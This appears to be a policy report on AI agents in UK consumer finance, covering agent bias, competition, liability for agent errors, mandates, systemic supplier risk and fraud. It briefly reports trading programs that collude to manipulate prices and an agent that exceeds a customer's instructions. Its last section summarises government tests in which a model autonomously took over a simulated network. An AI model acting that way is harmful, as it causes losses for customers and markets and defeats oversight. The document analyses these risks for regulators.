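Rapid switching helps savers only if agents choose well. Experiments with ordinary shopping suggest that agents can be biased even when nobody pays for placement. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents based on different models buy from a mock online shop. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. Position affected what the agents bought, and different models favoured different positions. The agents were less likely to buy products labelled as sponsored and more likely to buy those the platform endorsed. Their purchases also tended to be concentrated on a few products, and a model update could change which ones.

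Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found another bias in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation in which customers' agents dealt with agents representing businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality did.

Both experiments used 2025 models and involved no financial products, so the effects may be quite different in size for a savings account today. They still matter for Mills's argument because he concentrated on commercial bias, such as paid placement and incomplete connections, which regulators can look for in contracts. A bias in the model itself would not appear in a contract, and the interface's owner might not know about it. The FCA's AI Lab could test for it cheaply by giving agents the same savings accounts in different orders and checking whether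 their recommendations changed.

Agents may also judge price better than quality. A home insurance policy that costs £20 less may have an excess, the part of a claim the customer pays, that is £500 higher. If agents overlook this, insurers can win business by cutting cover. Mills noted that the FCA had already examined whether stronger price competition leads insurers to sell lower-quality products. He also accepted that a less effective interface might give too much weight to features other than price.

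### Brokers, small firms and incumbents

Intermediaries could lose a lot of business to AI agents. According to Mills, insurers sell only about 30% of home policies and 20% of motor policies directly, and around 90% of first-time buyers get their mortgage through a broker. If an agent can compare products and fill in the forms, customers may no longer need an intermediary for simple purchases.

Mortgage brokers are probably less likely than comparison sites to be replaced by AI agents. A first-time buyer may be making the largest purchase of her life and want one person to call when the lender asks for another document. Mills's research found that people trust AI more when less money is at stake. A comparison site offers less personal help, but it has connections to insurers that an AI company would otherwise have to build. MoneySuperMarket's ChatGPT app can be seen as an attempt to become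 a supplier to AI agents before they replace it. Mills concluded that AI may move intermediation to agents, platforms and data companies rather than end it.

It is less certain whether small firms gain overall. AI lets a small lender do work that used to require a larger staff, and some small firms told Mills they benefit when large ones pay to fix the problems with new tools. Those tools also reach small firms sooner than they used to. Mills had met firms abroad that were built around AI from the start and had taken business from traditional competitors. These firms show that entry is possible, but he would have been less likely to meet firms that tried the same thing and failed.

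Adoption figures favour incumbents. In a 2025 FCA survey of financial advice firms, 95% of large firms were using AI in the advice process or considering it, compared with 48% of small ones. The survey grouped firms using AI with those only considering it, so it shows little about how far ahead the large firms are. Mills gave a more concrete example of the incumbents' advantage. Anthropic's Mythos model can find weaknesses in software, and only the very largest incumbents could both get access to it and afford to test their systems against it.

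Large firms have more data, better-known brands and more bargaining power with AI suppliers. Small firms have an advantage only if agents can find their products and compare them on merit, so how agents connect to firms may matter more to them than the cost of AI. With open standards, a small building society offering the best savings rate could appear beside the largest banks, but it might not appear at all if direct deals dominate.

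### What the competition authority has done

The CMA has so far dealt with agents mainly through consumer law. In October 2025 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the CMA, the FCA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator, asked for evidence on agents in its *Call for Views* (2025). On 9 March 2026 the CMA published a research paper and guidance for businesses. They make clear that consumer law and the CMA's direct enforcement powers apply to an agent's actions just as they do to those of staff, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the research paper also warned of manipulation, bias, lock-in and loss of consumer agency.

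The launch of Muse tested this approach. The CMA talked to Meta for several weeks beforehand, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers (CMA, 2026). The CMA said it would closely review how Muse works in practice, and opened a form for people to report their experience of AI agents. Getting terms changed before launch is useful, and much faster than a court case. However, the CMA's launch-day statement did not describe the changes, so outsiders can't judge how much they achieved.

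This cooperation depends partly on the companies. In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The FCA's head of innovation said Meta had declined to test its assistant in the regulator's sandbox, according to FintecDaily.

Consumer law can deal with an assistant that hides paid placement, but does much less about one that openly recommends only firms that pay. The customer would know about the arrangement but still wouldn't be shown a small building society that couldn't afford the fee. Preventing that is a matter for competition law.

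In October 2025 the CMA gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which lets it impose rules on them. It could probably use that power if either company reserved the best access to a phone for its own assistant. To impose similar rules on a company such as OpenAI or Meta for its AI agent, the CMA would need a separate investigation and designation. By then, many customers might already have let one agent learn their finances.

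## Who is responsible when an AI agent acts

An agent that has access to a customer's finances can also move her money, and it will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose she has £25,000 in a current account and tells an agent to keep £5,000 there and move the rest to the easy-access savings account with the best rate. The agent moves £20,000 to an account paying 4.6% but misses the condition that she can withdraw the money only by closing the account, which takes several days and costs 90 days' interest, or £227.

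Six weeks later, a £6,000 builder's bill is due. Her current account holds only £5,000, so the payment fails and the builder adds a £100 late fee. She has lost £327. Customers can normally cancel a variable-rate savings account for free within 14 days, but she had left the matter to the agent and never read the terms.

One AI company supplied the agent and another built the model inside it. The agent made the transfer through Open Banking, the system that lets authorised companies start payments from a customer's account with her consent.

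### Who pays under present law

| Possible bearer of the loss | Why it might have to pay | Main obstacle | Can she use the Financial Ombudsman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | She chose the agent and set the £5,000 floor | She asked for easy access and didn't get it | Not applicable |
| Agent supplier | It carried out her instruction carelessly | Proof, and whether she paid for the service | Only for services the Ombudsman covers |
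| Current account bank | It made the transfer | She had agreed to a transfer of this kind | Yes, but she would probably lose |
| Savings provider | It may have described the account badly | Its terms may have been clear | Yes |
| Model provider | Its model misread the terms | It has no contract with her | Probably not |

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 mainly protect people against payments they did not authorise. A bank must normally refund such a payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most £35 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), the lawyer Malcolm Dowden identified three relevant sets of rules, covering consent, the customer's duty to follow her provider's terms, and liability for unauthorised payments. He pointed out that one must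 establish whether the agent exceeded its authority before deciding who is liable.

The customer would argue that she authorised a transfer only to an easy-access account. Her bank would reply that she agreed to let the agent move her savings, and that the money reached an account in her own name. The bank saw only the amount and destination, so it could not have known that she wanted an easy-access account. Even if she won, a refund is meant to reverse the payment, but her losses came from the exit charge and the late fee.

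She has a better claim against the agent's supplier. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and cannot exclude that duty in its terms. Choosing an account with an exit charge for someone who asked for easy access looks careless, so the supplier should probably pay the £227. Her claim to the £100 is more doubtful, because a higher floor would have covered the bill. If the agent was free, she may struggle to show she had a contract, and the Act's rules on digital content mostly protect people who have paid.

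Whether she can take the supplier to the Financial Ombudsman may depend on how it built the agent. Recommending a cash savings account is not a regulated activity, but starting payments from someone's bank account is, and the Ombudsman can consider complaints about that. An AI company could hire an authorised payment firm to start the payments. The payment firm would have carried out its instruction correctly, and the Ombudsman might be unable to consider a complaint against the company that chose the account. She would then have to go to court over £327, which few people would do.

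The Consumer Duty requires the savings provider to explain its exit charge clearly. If the provider advertised the account as "easy access" and mentioned the charge only on another page, the customer has a good complaint. The Duty's requirements are less clear when only software read the information, because the rules are about what customers understand.

The model provider is the least likely to pay her. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. The agent's supplier could claim against the model provider under the contract between them, though such contracts often cap liability.

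If her bank had supplied the agent, the bank would owe her the Consumer Duty, she could complain to the Ombudsman for free, and it would be up to the bank to recover any share of the loss from the model provider. Two customers could therefore lose the same £327 because of the same model and have very different chances of getting it back.

### Why a senior manager stays accountable

If a bank supplied the agent, one of its executives would also have to answer to the FCA. The FCA can fine or ban a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. One customer's £327 loss would not prove such a failure, and a fine would not compensate her. These penalties are meant to give executives a reason to prevent many similar losses.

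According to Albu, the FCA's November statement on agents applies this principle to the systems firms build and those they buy. Firms must also show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress.

At the first three levels of the autonomy spectrum, a manager can usually point to an employee who made the decision and had a chance to challenge the AI. At level 4, the firm has a record that someone approved each action, but the record doesn't show whether that person understood the action. At level 5, nobody approves individual actions. Mills warned that opaque models and drift could prevent the regulator from identifying who was responsible in practice, and prevent managers from exercising "meaningful human control".

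Managers would then have to rely on evidence about the system as a whole. Suppose a bank's agent makes 2 million transfers a month and gets one in a thousand wrong, affecting 2,000 customers. If staff check 1,000 transfers at random, there is a 37% chance that they find no mistakes. Checking 3,000 cuts that chance to 5%. Managers can therefore detect common errors with a fairly small sample, but rare errors and those confined to a small group, such as people with irregular incomes, are much harder to find. After a model update, last month's sample may also no longer reflect how the agent performs.

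The FCA has not said how much checking of this kind is enough. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argued that the good and poor practice the regulator published in October does little to clarify what it expects. Freshfields thinks regulators will give growing weight to firms' AI capability when they judge whether senior managers have done their job. That would make it risky for an executive to claim not to know how the agent works.

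### One instruction and hundreds of decisions

The Consumer Duty's emphasis on informed decisions is hard to apply to an agent that keeps acting. Our customer may have fully understood her instruction when she gave it. But an agent that compares rates every day decides 365 times a year whether to move her money, and she sees almost none of those decisions. If banks began attaching exit charges to their best rates, her instruction would carry a new risk.

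Mills wrote that one-off consent "may prove insufficient" for continuing autonomous action, and that customers may suffer harm before they know about it. Asking customers to approve each move would solve this in theory, but it would turn them from observers back into approvers, and people who get weekly requests tend to stop reading them. A firm could instead ask again only when something important changes, such as a new type of account, an exit charge or an unusually large transfer.

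*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA favours clear limits on what agents may do. Limits are easier to check than a customer's understanding, because a firm can test whether its agent breaks them. But a firm could respect every limit and still leave a customer with a poor account because she didn't know which limits to set.

Freshfields notes that firms using automated decision-making must also be transparent and let people meaningfully challenge the results. These requirements help a customer only after she has discovered a problem.

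### Is guidance enough?

Industry bodies mostly think the existing rules are adequate for AI agents. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and other financial firms, argued that regulators should not issue even new guidance on agents prematurely, and should concentrate on points that are uncertain. TheCityUK also focused on clarifying the existing rules. Mills held a similar view, as he thought accountability would remain clear at level 5 but become harder to exercise.

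The four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) also rely on existing law. Their joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026), sets out how that law applies to personal agents.

The UK government has been more willing to admit a gap. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), drawn up by the government's AI Champions for the sector, concludes that existing frameworks do not make responsibility and consumer protection clear enough when several agents and companies take part in a payment. The UK government (2026) accepted the recommendations addressed to it. An official also said, in a speech quoted by Burges Salmon, that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

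Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, explained the legal difficulty in a July speech reported by Pinsent Masons. A principal is normally responsible for what an agent does within the agent's remit, but an agent who goes beyond that remit becomes responsible. A human assistant who ignored our customer's request for easy access could be sued. Software has no legal personality, so Bailey asked whether it is better to treat an AI agent as a tool, with the principal liable for everything it does.

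Treating the agent as a tool would settle whether our customer is bound by the savings account's terms, but it would not stop her from claiming against the company that sold her a faulty tool. Bailey worried that full liability might lead firms to constrain agents in ways that hold back innovation. Some constraint seems acceptable, because a firm that profits from an agent is better placed than its customers to prevent mistakes or insure against them.

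The case for relying on guidance is strong where one authorised firm supplies the whole service, because that firm is already responsible and the FCA can explain what it expects without a new law. The case is weaker where an unauthorised company chooses the product, an authorised one moves the money and a third provides the model. Each could meet its own regulatory duties while the customer is left with a loss and no free way to recover it, and guidance can't extend the Ombudsman's jurisdiction to cover the claim.

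### Monitoring autonomy and checking models

Mills's third recommendation is to track the autonomy of AI systems, including those that act for customers, and to clarify firms' duties. It mostly concerns authorised firms, and the FCA would set expectations in proportion to autonomy and risk.

Mills also wanted firms to extend model risk management, the process by which a firm tracks its models, tests them and limits their use. The Bank of England's principles on it are for banks, and he asked the FCA and the PRA to support better methods for risks to customers as well. Smaller firms would have to develop their own governance too.

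A test before launch might check whether our savings agent can identify exit charges in 500 sets of account terms. Mills wanted testing to continue once a system is in use, with controls that detect when it operates outside its expected bounds. The supplier could count how many customers pay an exit charge within three months of a transfer, and stop the agent from opening new accounts if the number rises. This would catch some errors that nobody thought to test for, but only after the first customers had lost money.

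Since July the FCA has done more to clarify its expectations than to set out how it will monitor autonomy. Its November statement covers customers' own agents as well as those that firms deploy. According to Albu, firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider what liabilities they might take on by accepting an agent's payment instructions. These are the right questions, but the FCA leaves each bank to answer them itself. It plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology providers, which could produce more consistent answers.

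### The six building blocks of agentic finance

Mills's fifth recommendation is that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents. He identified six building blocks and argued that they must work together before agents can safely do more than assist people.

An agent needs data on what the customer wants, what is available, and what happened after it acted, which Mills called goal, observation and outcome data. Our agent's mistake probably came from its observation data, since the UK has no universal catalogue of financial products that software can read. It also lacked useful goal data, because nobody had told it about the builder.

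The UK has no register of companies that operate AI agents and no standard way to verify an agent, so a bank receiving an instruction may not be able to tell a genuine agent from an impersonator. Mills wanted each agent to have a registered identity linked to a verified person. He pointed to Estonia, where 99% of citizens have a digital ID, but did not propose a specific scheme for the UK.

**Authorisation.** A customer must be able to give an agent limited authority that she can withdraw, and firms must be able to check that authority in real time without asking her to log in again. Mills slightly overstated the limits of Open Banking consent in writing that it requires a person to click "approve" and can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks. Variable recurring payments already let customers authorise a series of transfers in advance, including between their own accounts,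 up to agreed amounts. But customers can't restrict this permission to accounts without an exit charge.

Lawmakers wrote the payment rules expecting a person to approve payments. Banks must usually apply strong customer authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. An agent that finds a better rate while its owner is asleep can't supply the owner's fingerprint.

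Mills argued that a bank unsure who would pay for an agent's mistake will make the customer confirm every step with the bank directly. Unclear liability could therefore keep agents at level 4 even if the technology were ready for level 5.

**Audit.** Customers and regulators need a record of what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result. Such a record could settle our customer's complaint, and the FCA could compare thousands of them to find out whether an agent keeps missing exit charges.

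A mandate would connect several of these blocks. Mills specified that it should be structured, verifiable, revocable and linked to an identity, and that it should state its scope and limits. For our customer, it might contain the following.

| Part of the mandate | What it might state |
|---|---|
| Identity | Her verified identity, the agent's registration and the company responsible for it |
| Scope | Open and close savings accounts in her name, and transfer money between them and her current account |
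| Limits | Keep at least £5,000 in the current account, and use only accounts with instant withdrawals and no exit charge |
| When to ask | Before any transfer above £10,000 or any change in an account's withdrawal terms |
| Duration | Six months, unless she cancels earlier |
| Proof | A digital signature that firms can check, and a log of every action taken under the mandate |

With this mandate, the savings provider's systems could have compared the limits with the account's terms and rejected the application. If the agent had opened the account anyway, the log would have shown that it exceeded its authority, making her claim much easier to prove. But a precise mandate could also shift blame onto the customer. If she had forgotten to rule out exit charges, the supplier could say it had followed exactly the mandate she signed. Suppliers should therefore have to start from protective defaults,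 such as no exit charges unless the customer agrees to one.

### Four routes to a trusted agent protocol

A protocol is a set of common rules that lets different companies' systems work together. Mills considered four ways to create one for agents. He did not give advantages and drawbacks for all of them, so the table fills in some of these.

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
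| The FCA develops a protocol for firms that build agents | Work could start without waiting for Open Finance | Companies outside the FCA's remit might ignore it |
| Industry and the FCA build standards into Open Finance | The standards would cover most financial products and reach much of the market | Open Finance may develop more slowly than AI |
| International bodies agree principles | Agents and firms could work across borders | Broad principles leave the technical details unsettled |
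| UK regulators build a protocol for the whole economy | One mandate could cover energy and phone contracts as well as savings | It may exceed the FCA's powers or capacity |

Mills preferred Open Finance because the FCA already has a roadmap for it, and because agents need standards for savings, insurance, investments and lending as well as payments. A separate industry committee could write the standards with input from regulators. Open Finance would also supply much of the observation data that our agent lacked. He accepted that agents might spread before Open Finance arrived, and suggested that the FCA could develop its own protocol first or alongside it.

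Companies might settle this before regulators do. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard that connects AI systems to outside tools and data, and the payment companies Stripe and Square already support it. Mills thought banks might adopt it voluntarily so that agents could connect to them. But it was designed for general use and lacks strong rules on identity, mandates and audit. A bank could also comply with it technically while sharing as little data as possible.

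Open Finance also carries a risk, because large technology companies might benefit most from easier access to financial data. Mills noted that the French bank Crédit Mutuel had called the EU's equivalent proposal a Trojan horse for such companies. Even so, his preference seems right for the full range of products. The best compromise may be for the FCA to agree a basic mandate and a register of agents first, in a form that Open Finance can later adopt.

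### Agentic payments and the timetable

The market is moving faster on payments than on the rest of agentic finance. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists several launches in spring 2026. In March, Visa began its Agentic Ready programme, with the UK and Europe in the first phase, and Stripe launched a protocol for payments between machines. In April, American Express introduced the first protection from a card network for purchases made by agents, and China's UnionPay published an open protocol. OpenAI and Stripe already had a protocol for shopping through agents. According to techUK, Mastercard chose the UK as the first European market for its agentic payment tools.

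Such payments can grow quickly. Mills reported that in China, Alipay processed 120 million transactions initiated by agents in one week in February 2026. But most of the new Western tools concern shopping, and purchase protection would not have helped our customer, who bought nothing. Mills also warned that the competing systems for verifying agents do not work together, which could leave customers with different rights on each platform and burden small firms that must support several systems.

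UK payment law is at an earlier stage. In March the FCA said it would consider whether regulation needs to change to support agentic payments. Payment Expert (2026) described this as a signal that the FCA might rewrite the rules, though the FCA had not committed to doing so. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, goes further and acknowledges that the current regulations "may not fully facilitate" agentic AI. The Treasury asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

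The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters, and the government does not appear to have published its response by 5 December. It has already committed to moving the detailed rules on strong customer authentication from legislation to the FCA's rulebook, where the FCA could adapt them to agents more quickly. In its analysis, Pinsent Masons also calls for a clear system for allocating liability. The government may keep important consumer protections in legislation, so the FCA might be able to change how an agent proves its authority but not who pays when the agent exceeds that authority.

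The UK government also intends to create a new right for variable recurring payments. Banks might then have to let an authorised payment company lodge a customer's mandate for a series of payments. New kinds of these payments began in 2026 under an industry scheme. The government has promised to lay before Parliament legislation for Open Banking's long-term framework by the end of the year.

Open Finance will take longer. The FCA's roadmap to delivery runs through 2030, according to The Payments Association. An agent could therefore get a workable mandate to move money well before it has standard data on the accounts it is choosing between. Until it has that data, our customer's agent could make the same mistake even with better authorisation. The FCA could reduce the risk fairly cheaply by asking savings providers to publish their withdrawal terms in a common machine-readable format.

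## Failures, fraud and cyber attacks that spread between firms

The savings agent that overlooked an exit charge cost one customer £327. If ten banks had bought the same agent, thousands of people might have lost money in the same week, and each bank would have seen only its own complaints. Mills argued that such risks concern the financial system as a whole. A bank can test its own models and keep a backup, but it can't see what its competitors depend on or stop a supplier's fault from reaching those competitors.

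He thought this could happen because many firms share a supplier, similar models make similar decisions, and regulators can't see these connections until something fails.

### When a shared supplier fails

If a widely used AI model goes offline, a well-prepared bank can switch its fraud checks to a second developer's model. But if 50 other firms have the same plan, the second developer may not have the capacity to serve them all. The firms would not have discovered this problem by testing their backups separately.

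No AI failure on this scale has yet hit British banks, so the best evidence comes from failures of ordinary technology. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and the UK tax authority's website. The three banks belong to one group, so the incident is weaker evidence of failure spreading between firms than if they were separate companies. Both outages caused a lot of inconvenience, but neither threatened the financial system.

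Financial firms now rely considerably on outside suppliers. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance on 26 October 2026. Third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

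The equivalent figure for cloud providers in the 2024 survey was 73%, and the top three model providers had 44% of the relationships firms reported, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. The rise from 73% to 79% may mean little, because only about 100 firms completed the whole 2026 survey and the two categories may not match exactly. Counting relationships also gives the same weight to a cloud service that runs a bank's payments as to one that stores its training videos. The figures show that the market is concentrated, but not how many services would stop if one supplier failed.

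International bodies share the concern. In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities worldwide, listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main AI risks. IOSCO, the global body for securities regulators, raised concerns about concentration and outsourcing in March 2025. These papers mostly collect the worries of authorities and firms, so they show wide agreement more than they add independent evidence.

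### When several lenders refuse the same people

A shared model can also do harm while it is working normally. Suppose five lenders use one supplier's model to read applicants' bank statements, and an update makes it treat irregular income as a sign of financial distress. Each lender receives 10,000 applications a month, including 200 from people such as freelance builders and actors. Before the update, each lender refused 40 of those 200, and afterwards it refuses 120.

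Each lender therefore refuses 80 more of its 10,000 monthly applications, a rise of 0.8 percentage points, which a manager could easily put down to normal monthly variation. Together, the five lenders refuse 400 more applications a month, all from the same kind of people.

Someone with an irregular income who is turned down would normally try another lender. If the five lenders used unrelated models that each refused 60% of this group at random, only about 8% of applicants would be refused by all five (0.6 to the fifth power). If all five followed the same model's decisions, 60% would. The true figure would be somewhere in between, because unrelated models still use the same bank statements, and lenders that share a model add their own data and set their own thresholds.

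Each of these lenders could find the fault by breaking down its refusals by type of income, and the Consumer Duty gives it a reason to do so. But it could not tell that four competitors had the same problem. The FCA could see that refusals had jumped at all five in the same week, but only if it collected the right data. Competition might also help, since a sixth lender with a different model could win good customers whom the others had refused. But that lender would have to notice them first, and several recent applications on their credit files could count against them.

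*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether shared components lead different decision-makers to fail the same people, using standard datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. The results for sharing a foundation model (a general model that each user adapts) were mixed and depended heavily on the method of adaptation. Lenders that adapt a common model in different ways may therefore avoid much of the problem. The study did not involve real lenders, so it doesn't show how often this happens in Britain.

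### Would AI traders follow the herd?

Firms' use of similar models could also move markets, which could affect people's pensions and investments. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) warned that a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In March 2026 it asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the committee was examining what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, and that the Bank warned these agents could amplify volatility and shortages of cash.

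Experiments so far have had mixed results. Researchers at the Wharton business school simulated markets in which AI programs traded with one another. According to 凤凰网, the programs never communicated but could still end up manipulating prices, because each kept responding to the others' trades. This is collusion rather than herding, but it does show that trading programs can produce a result nobody intended.

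Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested language models for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave the models a classic laboratory exercise in which each trader has some private information and can see what others have done. The models relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do. They herded more when instructed to maximise profit.

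This is encouraging, but the exercise gives each trader different information. Real agents may read the same news at the same moment and run on the same model, so they could all sell at once without copying each other.

For now, few firms let AI trade by itself. In the October survey, 86% of firms said they use AI, but its use in autonomous trading remains limited (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). According to 凤凰网, 80% of respondents have deployed AI agents, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades in the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions.

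These figures are good evidence against herding by autonomous traders today. They are less reassuring about lending and insurance pricing, where firms' decisions can converge even if people approve every one. If underwriters at different firms accept nearly everything the same model recommends, they will make similar decisions.

### The missing map

Regulators would find shared weaknesses more easily if they knew which firms depended on which suppliers. The Mills Review warned that regulators have a limited view of these dependencies and may not identify vulnerabilities until a disruption occurs. A list of each firm's direct suppliers would only partly solve this problem, as this invented example shows.

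| Firm | Direct supplier | Model inside the product | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | None, as it built the tool itself | Model X | Cloud B |
| Credit card lender | Credit-scoring company | Model X | Cloud A |
| Insurer | Claims software company | Model X | Cloud A |
| Financial adviser | Compliance software company | Model Y | Cloud A |

A fault in Model X would affect three of these firms, and a failure at Cloud A would affect a different three, even though no two of the firms buy from the same software company. They also use AI for different jobs, but this offers less protection than it seems to. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that research published by the European Central Bank in November similarly concluded that firms using AI for different purposes may still be exposed to the same risks.

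Firms may not be able to fill in the last two columns themselves. In the October survey, only 24% told the Bank and the FCA that they had a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% said they relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about them. Firms are unlikely to understate their understanding, so it could be worse than the survey suggests.

From 2027, firms will have to give regulators more detailed information about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. How useful this is for AI will depend on whether firms name the model underneath a product as well as the company that sold it. Developers also change their models far more often than firms file returns, so if a register recorded in January that certain lenders used Model X, the FCA might still not know which of them had received a faulty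 version in June.

### What critical third party oversight can reach

The UK's main legal response to the risks of shared suppliers predates concern about AI models. In 2021 the FPC concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could increase the risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers' resilience more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament gave regulators powers to do this in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

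The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, generally on the regulators' recommendation. It considers how important a supplier's services are to essential financial activities and how many firms use them, and it must let the supplier respond before making regulations that name it. By December 2026 the Treasury had designated nine suppliers, including large cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer.

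Designated suppliers must test how they would cope with severe scenarios and report serious incidents in stages to the regulators and affected firms. Regulators can also order an independent expert review (a "skilled-person review"), according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Each year, suppliers must submit a self-assessment and attend a meeting about their main risks. The rules also cover how suppliers manage their own supply chains, as Morrison Foerster notes.

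These powers suit an outage like Amazon's. Regulators can now ask the company how quickly it could restore the services that British banks use, and insist on improvements if recovery would take too long. A single bank has much less influence over a supplier of that size. But regulators can't prevent every failure, and designation doesn't by itself reduce the number of firms that depend on Amazon. It could even increase that number if buyers take designation as a mark of quality. The FCA has pointed out that designation is not the same as authorisation.

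The faulty lending model would probably fall outside this oversight. Its supplier is not on the list, and the FCA states that oversight is limited to the resilience of suppliers' services to financial firms. A model that stays online but gets freelancers' incomes wrong is arguably resilient. The FCA would have to act against each of the five lenders separately under the Consumer Duty, while the supplier kept selling the same version to others.

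Some AI models fall between these two cases because their developers also sell them through designated cloud companies, as Anthropic does through Amazon and OpenAI does through Microsoft. If regulators treated access to these models as one of a cloud company's systemic services, they could ask the company how it would keep the models available. A bank that bought the same model directly from the developer would not have that protection. The Treasury could extend it to such banks by designating developers once enough firms depend on them, but it would need wider powers, as Mills suggested, to deal with unfair or inaccurate answers.

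### Whether AI is changing fraud

Criminals can also exploit gaps between firms. A fraudster might find a victim on a social network, phone her, persuade her to pay from one bank and collect the money at another. The social network, the telecoms company and the banks each see only part of the crime. Mills expected AI to make such fraud faster, cheaper and more persuasive by 2030, but thought it "more likely to accelerate existing fraud typologies" than to create a new category of crime. Criminals use cloned voices to impersonate somebody the victim trusts and invented identities to open accounts in false names, both of which are old kinds of fraud.

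British fraud figures partly support him. Criminals stole £1.17 billion in 2024, about the same as in 2023, according to UK Finance, while confirmed cases rose by 12% to 3.3 million. In the first half of 2025, losses rose by 3% and cases by 17%. More crimes and a smaller average loss are roughly what one would expect if fraud had become cheaper to attempt. But the figures don't record whether criminals used AI. Most cases involve the use of card details or accounts without the owner's permission, and AI is only one possible explanation for these.

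AI's ability to persuade should matter most in authorised push payment fraud, where criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Cases fell by about 20% in 2024. In the first half of 2025 they fell by a further 8% compared with a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%, so the average loss per case rose by about a fifth. The scams that get through may have become more convincing, or banks may have got better at stopping small ones because they have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, since October 2024.

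The figures rule out a very large rise in losses up to mid-2025 and show no sign of a new type of crime. They are much weaker evidence about what criminals can do with the AI of late 2026. They also count only the crime that banks failed to stop, so criminals may be trying much harder than the losses suggest.

Mills allowed that if AI agents come to deal directly with one another, fraud may take place inside automated processes, where there is no person to deceive. This possibility fits his own claim poorly. The aim would still be theft, but defences such as a warning on the customer's screen would be useless.

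Mills's remedy is for banks, telecoms companies, online platforms and public authorities to share information sooner. Respondents complained that firms share intelligence slowly and inconsistently and struggle to detect new types of fraud, and that responses come too late to prevent harm. The government has called the UK's system for sharing information on economic crime "a complex patchwork". Mills proposed a minimum set of warning signs that everyone would collect in the same way, so that a bank could compare its suspicions about an account with a phone company's suspicions about a number. Sharing could also spread mistakes, because if one bank wrongly suspects an honest customer, every bank might come to suspect her.

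### What the tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because it can find weaknesses in software. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

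*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of the model by the government's AI Security Institute. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, each of which tests a particular skill. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

The institute also tested models on a simulated company network. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

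A bank's network should be considerably harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had no defensive software and no staff watching for intruders. The tests also did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms, and testers had given it access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Although Bailey said only "may", his remark went well beyond what these tests established.

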